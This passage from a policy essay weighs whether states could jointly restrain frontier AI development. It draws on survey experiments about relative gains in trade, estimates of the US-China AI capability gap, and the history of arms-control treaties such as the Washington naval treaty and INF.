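That result matters because AI restraint helps the rival too. A country that regards unrestricted development as normal may see a pause as a favour to its competitors, and refusing a favour is easier than doing harm. Once an agreement had been in force for some years, resuming development would look more like harming the other members. People might therefore find it easier to reject an agreement than to break one, although this extrapolates a long way from a game about small sums of money.

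The results also depend on what players are trying to maximise. If experimenters paid them according to their group's lead, harming the other group would be the best choice in the table and helping both groups would be the worst. A government that cared only about its lead would face the same incentives, whatever its citizens felt about the rival.

### Trade deals that also help the partner

Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, tested whether Americans like a trade policy less when it also benefits the trading partner. In late 2013 they described a proposed policy to a national sample of 2,350 people. Some respondents read that the United States would gain jobs and its trading partner would lose them, some read the reverse, and the rest read that both would gain. Mutz and Kim also varied the number of jobs, and respondents rated their support on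 a four-point scale.

Support was 69% higher on average when the United States gained jobs. In the most lopsided version, where one American lost a job and 1,000 people abroad gained one, only 22% were in favour. But as long as Americans gained jobs, average support was about the same whether the partner gained or lost them, at 2.78 in one case and 2.74 in the other, a difference well within chance. In Grieco's terms, the average respondent had a k close to zero.

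That average combines groups with opposite preferences. Respondents above the median on social dominance orientation, a preference for a hierarchy in which some groups stand above others, preferred the policy that hurt the partner, while those below it preferred the one that helped both countries. The half of respondents who believed that trade helps one country's employment at the expense of the other's also preferred the policy that hurt the partner. The two traits were almost uncorrelated, and each had a separate effect when Mutz and Kim included both in the same analysis.

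Respondents also thought the United States gained more when its partner lost jobs, even though the stated American gain was the same. A person can therefore care only about absolute gains and still seem to care about relative ones, because they judge their own country's gain by looking at how the other country did. This could be a problem for joint AI restraint, because its main benefit is avoiding a disaster, and voters may find it easier to see how their country compares with China than how much safer they are.

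The trade policies are only partly comparable to restraint. A country that pauses alone gives up something while its rival gains, as in the version that most respondents disliked, but it may also make its own citizens safer. None of the trade policies had such a benefit.

### Losing ground and causing harm

Yeung and Quek (2022), in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, point out a difficulty with Mutz and Kim's comparison. A policy that causes job losses in the partner country improves America's relative position but also hurts people. Respondents may like the first effect and dislike the second, and the two reactions could cancel out.

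To separate them, Yeung and Quek surveyed 1,733 Americans in August 2018, during the trade war with China. They recruited respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The trading partner in the survey was either China or an unnamed "Country X". Half the respondents considered removing import limits, which would benefit both countries. The others considered imposing limits, which would benefit Americans and hurt the partner. Some also read that the partner's gain or loss would be significantly greater than the American gain. The table gives average support on a scale from 0 to 6.

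| Policy | Partner | Without the extra information | Told that the partner's gain or loss is greater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove limits: both gain | China | 4.40 | 3.69 |
| Remove limits: both gain | Country X | 4.89 | 4.59 |
| Impose limits: partner loses | China | 3.39 | 2.82 |
| Impose limits: partner loses | Country X | 3.38 | 2.58 |

When both countries gained, support fell if the partner gained more, by about 0.7 points when the partner was China and 0.3 when it was Country X. Respondents were thus willing to give up some benefit to avoid falling behind. Even so, average support for the deal that favoured China stayed above the midpoint of 3, so concern about relative gains did not turn the average respondent against it.

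Support for import limits fell when the trading partner's loss was greater, even when the partner was China. It should have risen if people simply wanted the largest possible lead. Yeung and Quek attribute the fall to concern for others, and note that refusing a deal that helps both sides does no active harm compared with the status quo. This fits the laboratory finding that people are more willing to withhold help than to cause harm.

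These results suggest that many people dislike being behind but do not want to get further ahead at someone else's expense. This matters for restraint because, in the two-state example, only a state that also enjoys being ahead would race against a rival that had stopped. The average respondent in Yeung and Quek's survey does not seem to want that kind of lead, but respondents high in social dominance orientation in Mutz and Kim's survey may.

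It is less clear that the respondents were thinking about power. Someone who simply dislikes unequal bargains would object both when the partner gains much more and when it loses much more, which is the pattern in the table. Fear of Chinese power should make the objection to the partner gaining more stronger for China than for an unnamed country. It does seem stronger, but the difference between the two drops is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

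Voters' motive affects what an agreement would have to offer. If they object to unfairness, equal limits on both sides would answer much of the objection. If they fear the rival's power, equal limits might not be enough, because the same amount of computing power could benefit one side more than the other.

### Which countries count as rivals

Rousseau (2002), in *Motivations for Choice*, found that how much people care about relative gains depends on their beliefs, the opponent and the situation. People also often followed other rules, such as equity. In one experiment, which Yeung and Quek summarise, Rousseau asked American students and members of the public in Virginia about a trade agreement that would bring the United States small gains and its partner large ones. They were more likely to support it if the partner was Russia or Canada than if it was China or Japan.

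Economic rivalry is a likely explanation for that result, since Japan and China were much stronger competitors in American markets than Russia. Military hostility alone cannot explain it, because Japan was an American ally and Russia had recently been the main enemy. A country could therefore be a rival in AI without being a military threat, and voters might press their government not to let even its allies get ahead.

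Hostility toward the partner can matter too. Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro wrote twelve trade scenarios that varied the split of gains and whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, rich or poor. According to Yeung and Quek, the American respondents most favored trade restrictions when the United States lost ground to a rich enemy. In Yeung and Quek's own findings, concern about China's gains was especially strong among nationalists, defined as those who agreed that everyone should support their country even when it is wrong.

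The value of k therefore seems to depend on the partner, as Grieco expected. For Americans thinking about AI, China is rich, a strong economic competitor and a potential enemy, all features that raised k in these studies. However, the surveys asked about trade, where falling a little behind does not usually threaten a country's survival. Respondents could be considerably more concerned about a rival's gains if they believed that an AI lead would lead to military power.

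### Public support for slowing AI

Opinion polls show wide support for caution about AI, but this does not imply support for holding back alone. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported it.

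Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the institute, cite its finding that 64% of Americans believe superintelligence "should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable". They add that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates it. The wording they quote does not specify who would have to hold back, so a respondent who imagined a worldwide ban and one who imagined a rule for American companies could both have agreed.

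Older polls are similarly ambiguous. Roussel and colleagues report that in a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. About 60% supported the institute's call that year for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. The call was addressed to all AI laboratories, so respondents could support it without accepting that American companies should stop while Chinese ones continued.

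Critics often attack a unilateral moratorium rather than the joint one in the polls. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation, argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence with about $53 billion of investment. A voter could consistently agree with the critics about a unilateral moratorium and with the 64% about a joint one.

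The 64% majority in favour of holding back on superintelligence would disappear if about 22% of its supporters changed their minds. In Yeung and Quek's survey, learning that China would gain more from removing import limits cut support for removing them by about 11 percentage points. A drop of that size would leave 53% in favour of holding back. But the trade policy still made Americans better off, and Mutz and Kim's respondents reacted far more strongly when Americans lost jobs. Support for restraint could therefore fall by much more if people learned that China was not taking part.

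A poll could settle much of this by asking the same people whether their country should pause if China verifiably did, and whether it should pause if China did not. Those who answered yes and then no would have the preferences of an assurance game. Those who answered no both times would want to continue even if China had stopped, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Those who answered yes both times would support unilateral restraint. A question that does not mention China cannot distinguish the first group from the third.

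### Voters and officials

Officials may not share the public's preferences. Mutz and Kim found that older, better-educated and richer people were more likely to see trade as a contest in which one country's gain is the other's loss. Senior officials tend to fit that description, so they might care more about relative gains than the average voter does. But they also know more about the subject and can consult experts, which could make them more worried about either a rival or an accident.

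*Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, a 2015 article, presents experimental evidence on political and military leaders, who are closer to the people who make such decisions. It examines relative status, which scholars had long linked to conflict without much evidence that one causes the other. Status is related to relative power but differs from it, since a state can lose face by signing a treaty that preserves its power, or gain prestige from a space programme that adds little to it. How leaders respond to a loss of status is therefore indirect evidence of whether they would reject an AI agreement that left a rival slightly stronger.

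Public opinion still matters in countries where leaders must win elections. Mutz and Kim note that both main candidates in the 2016 American presidential election opposed major trade agreements. Their experiment showed that people's support changes with who they believe gains, and leaders can influence those beliefs. A government that wanted an AI agreement would have reason to publicise evidence that its rivals were also holding back, while one that preferred to race could win support by describing the same agreement as a concession.

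## How much advantage a lead in AI brings

The race models assumed a value for a lead, and the survey respondents could only guess it. In the ten-state example, this value was d, the position that a restraining state loses to each rival that continues. The value depends on how long the lead lasts, how much military or economic power it brings, and whether the lead grows by itself.

### A lead of about half a year

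Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many tests into a single index. It measures China's lag on a given day as the time since the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model does that day, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The gap was never shorter than four months, and it reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4.

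Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, while the leading American ones are closed. The gap between open and closed models is therefore a rough guide to the gap between the countries. Epoch AI put it at four months for January to May 2026, but by a lenient standard. Epoch refits its index many times on random resamples of the test results, and counts an open model as having caught up with an earlier closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of these refits. If the open model's best-estimate score must be higher than the closed model's, the gap is six months. A cruder estimate is about seven months, because the gap averaged 8 points on the index and Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

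Official tests give similar results. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), estimates each model's ability from the tasks it solves, taking their difficulty into account. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the frontier. The tests that DeepSeek chose to report suggested a gap of about two months. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek's model was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's latest. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

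That pattern suggests that developers tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also says private tests might overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host Chinese models for testers may run them badly.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open model with the earlier closed model that performed most like it. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as a model the American company Anthropic had released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched a model released nearly seven months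 earlier. Open models from 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

News reports often give a much smaller gap because they use a different measure. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a 2.7% difference from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites one of around 3%. The Stanford figure compares ratings of 1,503 for the American model and 1,464 for the Chinese one on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers (Heffernan, *United States vs China*, 2026). A 39-point difference on such a scale means that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The 2.7% figure has little meaning because the scale has no natural zero, and it cannot be converted into a lead in months.

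The gap has not closed since then. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months in late 2026, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that it might widen to nine. American developers have stayed ahead for more than three years, but they have had each new capability to themselves for only about half a year.

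If the United States paused alone for a year, Chinese developers who kept up their present pace would catch up after about seven months and finish the year five months ahead. But they might well slow down, because some of their progress comes from distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training, which would give it a 13-month lead without distillation. Copying would then account for about half of China's catching up, and a paused leader would offer nothing new to copy. The estimate is second-hand and untested, but it suggests a slowdown, as does Gan's assumption that a follower takes twice as long to catch up with a halted leader as the original gap would suggest.

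### What a cyber lead can do

A gap of a few months can mean a large difference in capability. On 18 July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its Arena results in one kind of web programming. Five days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well behind in cyber attack.

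| | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the best |
| Software flaws, out of 41, that the model used to run any code it liked | 0 | 20 on average |

The last row matters most for state power, because an attacker who can run any code on a machine controls it. Three months before Kimi K3 appeared, two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had seen. When capability jumps like this, a state a few months behind may be unable to do something its rival does routinely.

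The tests leave out much of what would matter in a conflict. The simulated network had no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. The 41 flaws were all in one component of the Chrome browser, and the models did not have to find them. The American models ran with their safeguards off, so the results overstate what the public can do with them but may be a fair guide to what a government could do.

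A real advantage in cyber attack may still be worth little in war. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, cites research showing that even wars involving leading cyber powers have seen few very damaging cyberattacks. That research dates from 2022, before AI could carry out an attack by itself.

A short lead may be worth more for defence. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. If the country with the best model uses that time to repair its own systems thoroughly, the best targets will be gone by the time a follower gets the same capability. A country that restrains itself when others do not gives up this head start as well as its advantage in attack.

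A lead that threatens nuclear forces would be far more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI might locate missiles and submarines, or how autonomous weapons might disable the systems that command them. A nuclear power that merely believed a rival could do this might be more likely to launch on ambiguous warnings. No public evaluation measures these capabilities. The official tests therefore show that a lead of several months matters in one area of conflict, but they cannot show whether it could ever be decisive.

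### Who profits from better models

The commercial gap between the US and China is much wider than the gap in capability. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at over $65 billion a year by August 2026. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, though CAISI (2026) judges that its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what Anthropic and OpenAI do.

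A half-year lead is only one cause of this difference. Chinese developers also give their best models away and have far fewer chips to serve customers with. But the American companies' profits, and the investment those profits attract, help them stay ahead. Heffernan cites a projection that the largest American technology companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, compared with $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts.

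The gains from AI look smaller at the scale of a whole country. Anthropic's revenue is about 0.2% of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion. Revenue does not include what customers gain, and Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index reports productivity gains of 14% to 50%. Economic growth would have soared if those gains applied across the economy. It has not, so they must be confined to particular kinds of work. The same summary reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real-world tasks, which limits what AI can do for farming, construction or weapons manufacturing.

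The advantage a lead brings also depends on how much better the leader's AI is than what everyone else can use, and for many purposes the difference is small. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test by Bloomberg Businessweek in which seven American and Chinese models built the same online coffee shop. Most of the shops worked fully. Building one cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with a model from Alibaba. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models, and a San Francisco start-up called Polsia cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching to one. Cloutier and colleagues likewise judge that the best open models can now do many of the tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

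A country whose developers paused could therefore keep using a rival's models. It would lose developers' profits and perhaps some of its best engineers, but its hospitals and factories would keep most of the benefit. That would change if the rival stopped publishing its models or cut off access, as it might once it was no longer behind. The country would have reason to fear dependence on its rival more than a modest loss of income.

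### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that economic power shifts towards the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely, which may not be the country that invented it. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, are useful in almost every industry, but only after firms have reorganised their work and trained people to use them. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts across American industry, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers.

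Ding and Allan Dafoe applied similar reasoning to military power in a 2023 paper. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's summary of it, the history of earlier general-purpose technologies suggests that a country is rather unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. Strength on the battlefield depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Better software does not build these weapons. Better robotics might, but robotics is improving more slowly.

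If Ding is right, a country that holds back at the frontier gives up less advantage than it seems to. It could stop training more powerful models and still spend years putting existing ones to use in its schools, clinics and factories. A rival with better models but fewer people able to apply them might gain very little relative to it. The country would lose a lot of advantage only if restraint also slowed adoption, for example by making firms reluctant to invest in tools that would not improve.

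The main reply is that AI may spread faster than electricity did. A factory had to replace its steam engine and rearrange its machines before it got much out of electric power, while a firm can use a new model over the internet the day it comes out. AI might also help firms adapt, by rewriting old software or training staff. Anthropic's revenue has risen to $65 billion a year, which shows that some firms have already adopted AI on a large scale. But much of that spending is on programming, which needs little reorganisation. Running a hospital with AI would raise questions of law and liability that would remain even with better models.

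Faster spread of AI would not necessarily increase the leader's advantage, since a technology that spreads through an economy in months may spread to other countries just as quickly, as open-weight models have so far. The leader gains most if AI spreads quickly at home and slowly abroad, which would probably require its government to restrict access.

### Leads that grow

All this assumes that half a year's progress is worth about the same next year as this year. It may not be, because AI can help with AI research. People who expect an "intelligence explosion" think each generation of AI will speed up work on the next, so that a small lead becomes an enormous one.

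How much advantage a lead brings depends on whether AI progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose a leader and a follower start from the same level, the follower six months later. Each takes six months to double the efficiency of its AI for the first time, and neither adds people or chips. If better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of further progress slows it down, each doubling might take 20% less time than the one before. If not, each might take 25% more. The table shows how many doublings each side has completed.

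| Months since the leader started | 20% less time per doubling: leader | Follower | 25% more time per doubling: leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 27 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the follower always stays six months behind. If each doubling in efficiency takes less time than the last, the leader's AI is 32 times as efficient as the follower's after 27 months. If each doubling takes longer, the leader's AI is never more than twice as efficient. So the length of a lead in months isn't enough to determine how much it will be worth. Doublings could not keep speeding up this way for long, since there would be infinitely many by month 30, but the leader might need only a few of them.

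The most important open question about the value of a lead is therefore whether the feedback has become strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and co-authors concluded in September 2026 that it had not. Epoch's figures give some indirect support, since the best score on its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024. However, the scale of the index is partly a matter of convention, so a straight line does not rule out acceleration in what models can do. Epoch also cannot score models that companies keep to themselves, which are the most likely to be speeding up research.

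Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Brundage and Werner that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it. They acknowledge that better algorithms might avoid these diminishing returns, because a more capable system could design more efficient training methods for its successor without more chips. For a government, then, the September 2026 finding is reassuring about a short pause that begins soon, but much less so about one that leaves a rival free to cross the threshold alone.

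### Whether the winner could dominate the rest

The usual argument for racing rests on a stronger claim, that the first state to build AI as capable as people in every field gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate all the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the resulting game and revise its payoffs in two steps. Where only one state races, the table lists the racer's payoff first.

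| | Usual case for racing | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| One races | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

An AI race between two states is usually a prisoner's dilemma. Counting the dangers of the race makes the outcome worse but doesn't change either state's best choice. The temptation to race alone shrinks only if a lead brings less advantage. One argument that it would is that AI may improve gradually. If AI capability rises through many levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so a decisive advantage would require a very long lead.

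Rivals also have ways to prevent a long lead. AI companies are generally thought to have reached the second or third of five levels of computer security, and only the fifth would keep out the best-equipped states. A follower that could not match a leading model could therefore steal it. If theft failed, it could resort to sabotage or the attacks on data centres that Katzke and Futerman warn of.

The payoffs support a weaker conclusion than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw. They point out that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, because a state whose rival holds back does equally well by racing or holding back. But a state whose rival races still does better by racing, so a state with any doubt about its rival should race. Holding back makes sense only if joint restraint is clearly better than racing alone, as in their later version, where the payoffs are 5 and 3. If a race is still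 worth 1 to each side in that version, a state should hold back when it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in three.

The strongest objection to their argument about gradual progress is the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which the leader might pass through 15 levels while the follower passed through two. They answer that such rapid development would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state would have the advantage. This is a good reason to fear winning, but a government that thought its rival had a fair chance of keeping control would still have to worry about being dominated.

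Like Katzke and Futerman, they set aside leads that are valuable but not decisive, because they do not count competition for such leads as a race. Yet restraint could seriously harm a state without leading to its conquest, for example if the state lost a tenth of its export income and could no longer protect its power grid.

### Why governments may assume the stake is large

Present evidence suggests that a state that holds back alone for a few months would put a moderate amount of advantage at risk. Others can copy or buy most of what the leader has, and the measured gap has stayed at around half a year. But the evidence on cyber attacks, like the leading companies' revenues, suggests that more is at stake. A state that held back for several years would also run the risk that AI begins to accelerate AI research in the meantime.

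Governments tend to talk as if the stakes were already very large. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, opens by calling AI a contest that will shape the balance of power for decades. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows.

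Amodei's rule would work only if people could agree on how big a lead is enough. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington that question and found nobody with a clear answer. Tests have repeatedly put Chinese models months behind, but Americans still describe China as catching up, partly because they suspect it has strengths that the tests miss. Qian argues that the desired lead depends on how threatened people feel, so a wider lead might never make them comfortable. This fear is somewhat useful to companies. El Financiero notes that American AI firms have cited competition with China while developing at full speed, although several now support some kind of slowdown.

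Even so, a well-informed government that is independent of industry can still act as if the stake were large. In the two-state example, a state restrained itself alone only if d was below 1.5. Suppose its advisers are 97% sure that d is 1, but see a 3% chance that a lead will prove close to decisive and d will be 20. The expected value of d is then 1.57, so the state races. Better measurements of today's models would not remove that 3%, because it concerns systems that nobody has built. Verified restraint by a rival would reassure the government more.

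## What the record of arms control treaties shows

A state that limits its weapons, like one that holds back on AI, risks letting a rival pull ahead. If the ten-state example is right, an arms treaty should need all the states whose weapons threaten its members, but no others. States rarely sign arms control treaties. *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), by the political scientist Jane Vaynman, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or fewer than one a year. Even that count includes demilitarised zones and terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

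### Inspection that assures and inspection that exposes

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, when they could then settle their disputes on the same terms as if both had armed, and save the money. They argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. But inspectors learn more than whether the state is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base.

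An agreement therefore has to make detection likely enough to deter cheating. But inspection must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack, or to build more weapons, than to keep the agreement. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, assuming that a state complies only if its rival has at least a 60% chance of catching it if it cheats.

| Weapons | Chance that spies and satellites alone would detect cheating | Highest chance that inspectors can reach without exposing too much | Outcome |
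|---|---|---|---|
| Warships | 80% | not needed | Agreement without inspectors |
| Missiles | 30% | 70% | Agreement with inspectors |
| Armies | 30% | 50% | No agreement |

A treaty needs a higher chance of detecting cheating when cheating would work faster or bring a larger advantage. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less inspection than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter much more when the other side has none.

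Surprisingly, they find that two rivals could always reach an agreement if inspectors learned nothing except whether a state was complying, however large an advantage cheating would bring. With perfect monitoring, a state that began to arm would be detected at once, and its rival would be no worse off than if they had never agreed. So a large positional stake does not by itself rule out restraint, but it increases the inspection required, possibly beyond what a state can safely allow.

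### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. One of their cases is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. He had good reason to worry, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. The case shows how inspection can endanger a government, but it involved a strong state disarming a weak one, which is very different from two rivals holding back together.

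The great powers between the world wars are a closer match. They discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. Conscription let a country expand its army quickly, and airliner factories could soon turn out bombers, so only intrusive inspection would have caught cheating. Britain refused to accept such inspection. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. If France found out, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

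Capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were the main warships of every major fleet, were much easier to limit. They took years to build, usually in the open, and had no civilian equivalent. The Admiralty expected to hear of a new battleship before long. The naval powers could therefore agree on limits without inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman compare failed Cold War negotiations with later ones that succeeded. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing each side's missiles and bombers at existing levels. The Soviet Union rejected the proposed inspections, which American officials privately thought would also reveal too much about their own side. SALT I, signed in 1972, relied on satellites instead. It limited silos and submarines because satellites could detect them better than the missiles inside.

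Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites for this success, but the satellites are only part of the explanation. American satellites had been sending back photographs since 1960, although they improved a great deal afterwards. Coe and Vaynman also mention, in a footnote to their appendix, that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. By 1972 the Soviet Union had largely caught up in missiles, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of better monitoring from that of a more equal position.

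The negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty are better evidence. The missiles it covered travelled on mobile launchers that were hard to track by satellite. In the early 1980s the United States called for inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. In the second round of talks, it proposed permanently monitoring a single production site, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving the factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership also concluded that its generals were hiding waste and incompetence more than real secrets. The two sides signed the treaty in December 1987. AI chips that reported only whether a training run had exceeded a limit would work on the same principle as the sensor.

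### Five navies

The naval treaties can show how outsiders affect an agreement, which Coe and Vaynman's two-state model cannot. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain and the United States each accepted a limit of 525,000 tons of capital ships, Japan accepted 315,000, and France and Italy accepted 175,000 each. These five countries had nearly all the world's modern battleships, because the Treaty of Versailles had disarmed Germany, and revolution and civil war had ruined Russia's fleet. The treaty therefore included every naval rival that mattered and left out almost everyone else, as the ten-state example predicts.

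The ratios show how much the members cared about relative position. Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage but settled for 60%, partly because American codebreakers had read its delegation's instructions and knew it would accept the lower figure. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes this ratio as one the United States and Britain imposed to keep their advantage. But the treaty also limited fortified bases in the Pacific, which made it harder for either country's navy to attack Japan in its own waters. Maurer argues that successful agreements often serve several purposes in this way. A country with less computing power might likewise accept a lower AI cap if the agreement also restricted the uses of AI it feared most.

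The treaty capped the size of cruisers but not their number, and the navies began to compete in cruisers instead. The London treaty of 1930 limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines too, but only for Britain, the United States and Japan. France and Italy refused these limits, mainly because Italy demanded equality with France. Britain would therefore be bound while two Mediterranean navies outside the limits were free to build.

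The negotiators dealt with this through Article 21, often called the escalator clause. If new ships built by an outsider threatened a member's security, the member could exceed its limit after telling the other members how much it needed and why. The others could then add ships in proportion. If Britain answered a French programme with 20,000 extra tons of heavy cruisers, the United States could also add 20,000, and Japan, with its limit of 60%, could add 12,000.

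In the ten-state example, members facing an outsider can either accept losing ground to it or give up restraint altogether. The escalator clause offers a middle option that can preserve an agreement when a lesser rival stays out. It may also discourage the outsider from building, because new French cruisers would lead to more British ones. Its weakness is that one outsider's programme can raise the limits for all members, even those it does not threaten. There is little evidence of how well the clause works. Britain used it in 1936, but only to keep some old destroyers it was due to scrap.

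The clause did not stop Japan from leaving. Japan had come to resent its lower ratio, and in December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired along with most of the London limits at the end of 1936. Coe and Vaynman attribute the collapse to political changes in Germany and Japan, and Maurer notes that both countries also cheated on their naval commitments. Restraint soon weakened without Japan, which had one of the three strongest navies. Britain, the United States and France signed a weaker treaty in 1936 that limited the size of ships but not their total tonnage. Two years later, suspecting that Japan was building larger battleships, they raised the maximum size from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

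Japan was building battleships of more than 60,000 tons. Foreign governments knew that it was building something large but badly underestimated the size of the ships and their guns. Even battleships were much easier to count than to measure. AI inspectors might have the same difficulty if they could find every large data centre but not tell how capable the models inside were.

### Two superpowers and China

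The 1987 INF Treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union. It banned their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. China was free to build such missiles, but at the time it had too few to worry either side.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Russia denied. The United States stayed in the treaty until August 2019. Its official reason for withdrawing was the Russian violation, but President Trump also mentioned China when he announced the plan to withdraw. In 2017 the commander of American forces in the Pacific had told Congress that about 95% of the missiles in China's rocket force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it.

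It is hard to say which reason mattered more. The violation gave the United States legal grounds to leave and helped it win the support of its European allies. But past violations had not led it to withdraw. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) points out that the Soviet Union broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and the United States remained in that treaty and negotiated the INF Treaty anyway. China's missiles gave the United States something to gain by leaving, and in 2024 it deployed a new land-based launcher of the previously banned type to the Philippines. The most plausible explanation is that Russia's cheating made the treaty less useful to the United States, and China's build-up increased the disadvantage of staying in it.

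The INF Treaty had no escalator clause, so a member that wanted to respond to China's missile build-up had to leave. Such a clause might have allowed the United States to deploy some missiles in Asia while keeping the ban in Europe. Russia would probably have objected, since missiles based in Asia can also reach Russian territory.

A similar dispute surrounded the end of New START, which limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reports that, for the first time since the 1970s, the two countries had neither agreed limits nor talks on new ones. President Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for a time. According to Kommersant, the United States was unwilling to restrict itself while China was building up, and would accept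 a new agreement only if China took part.

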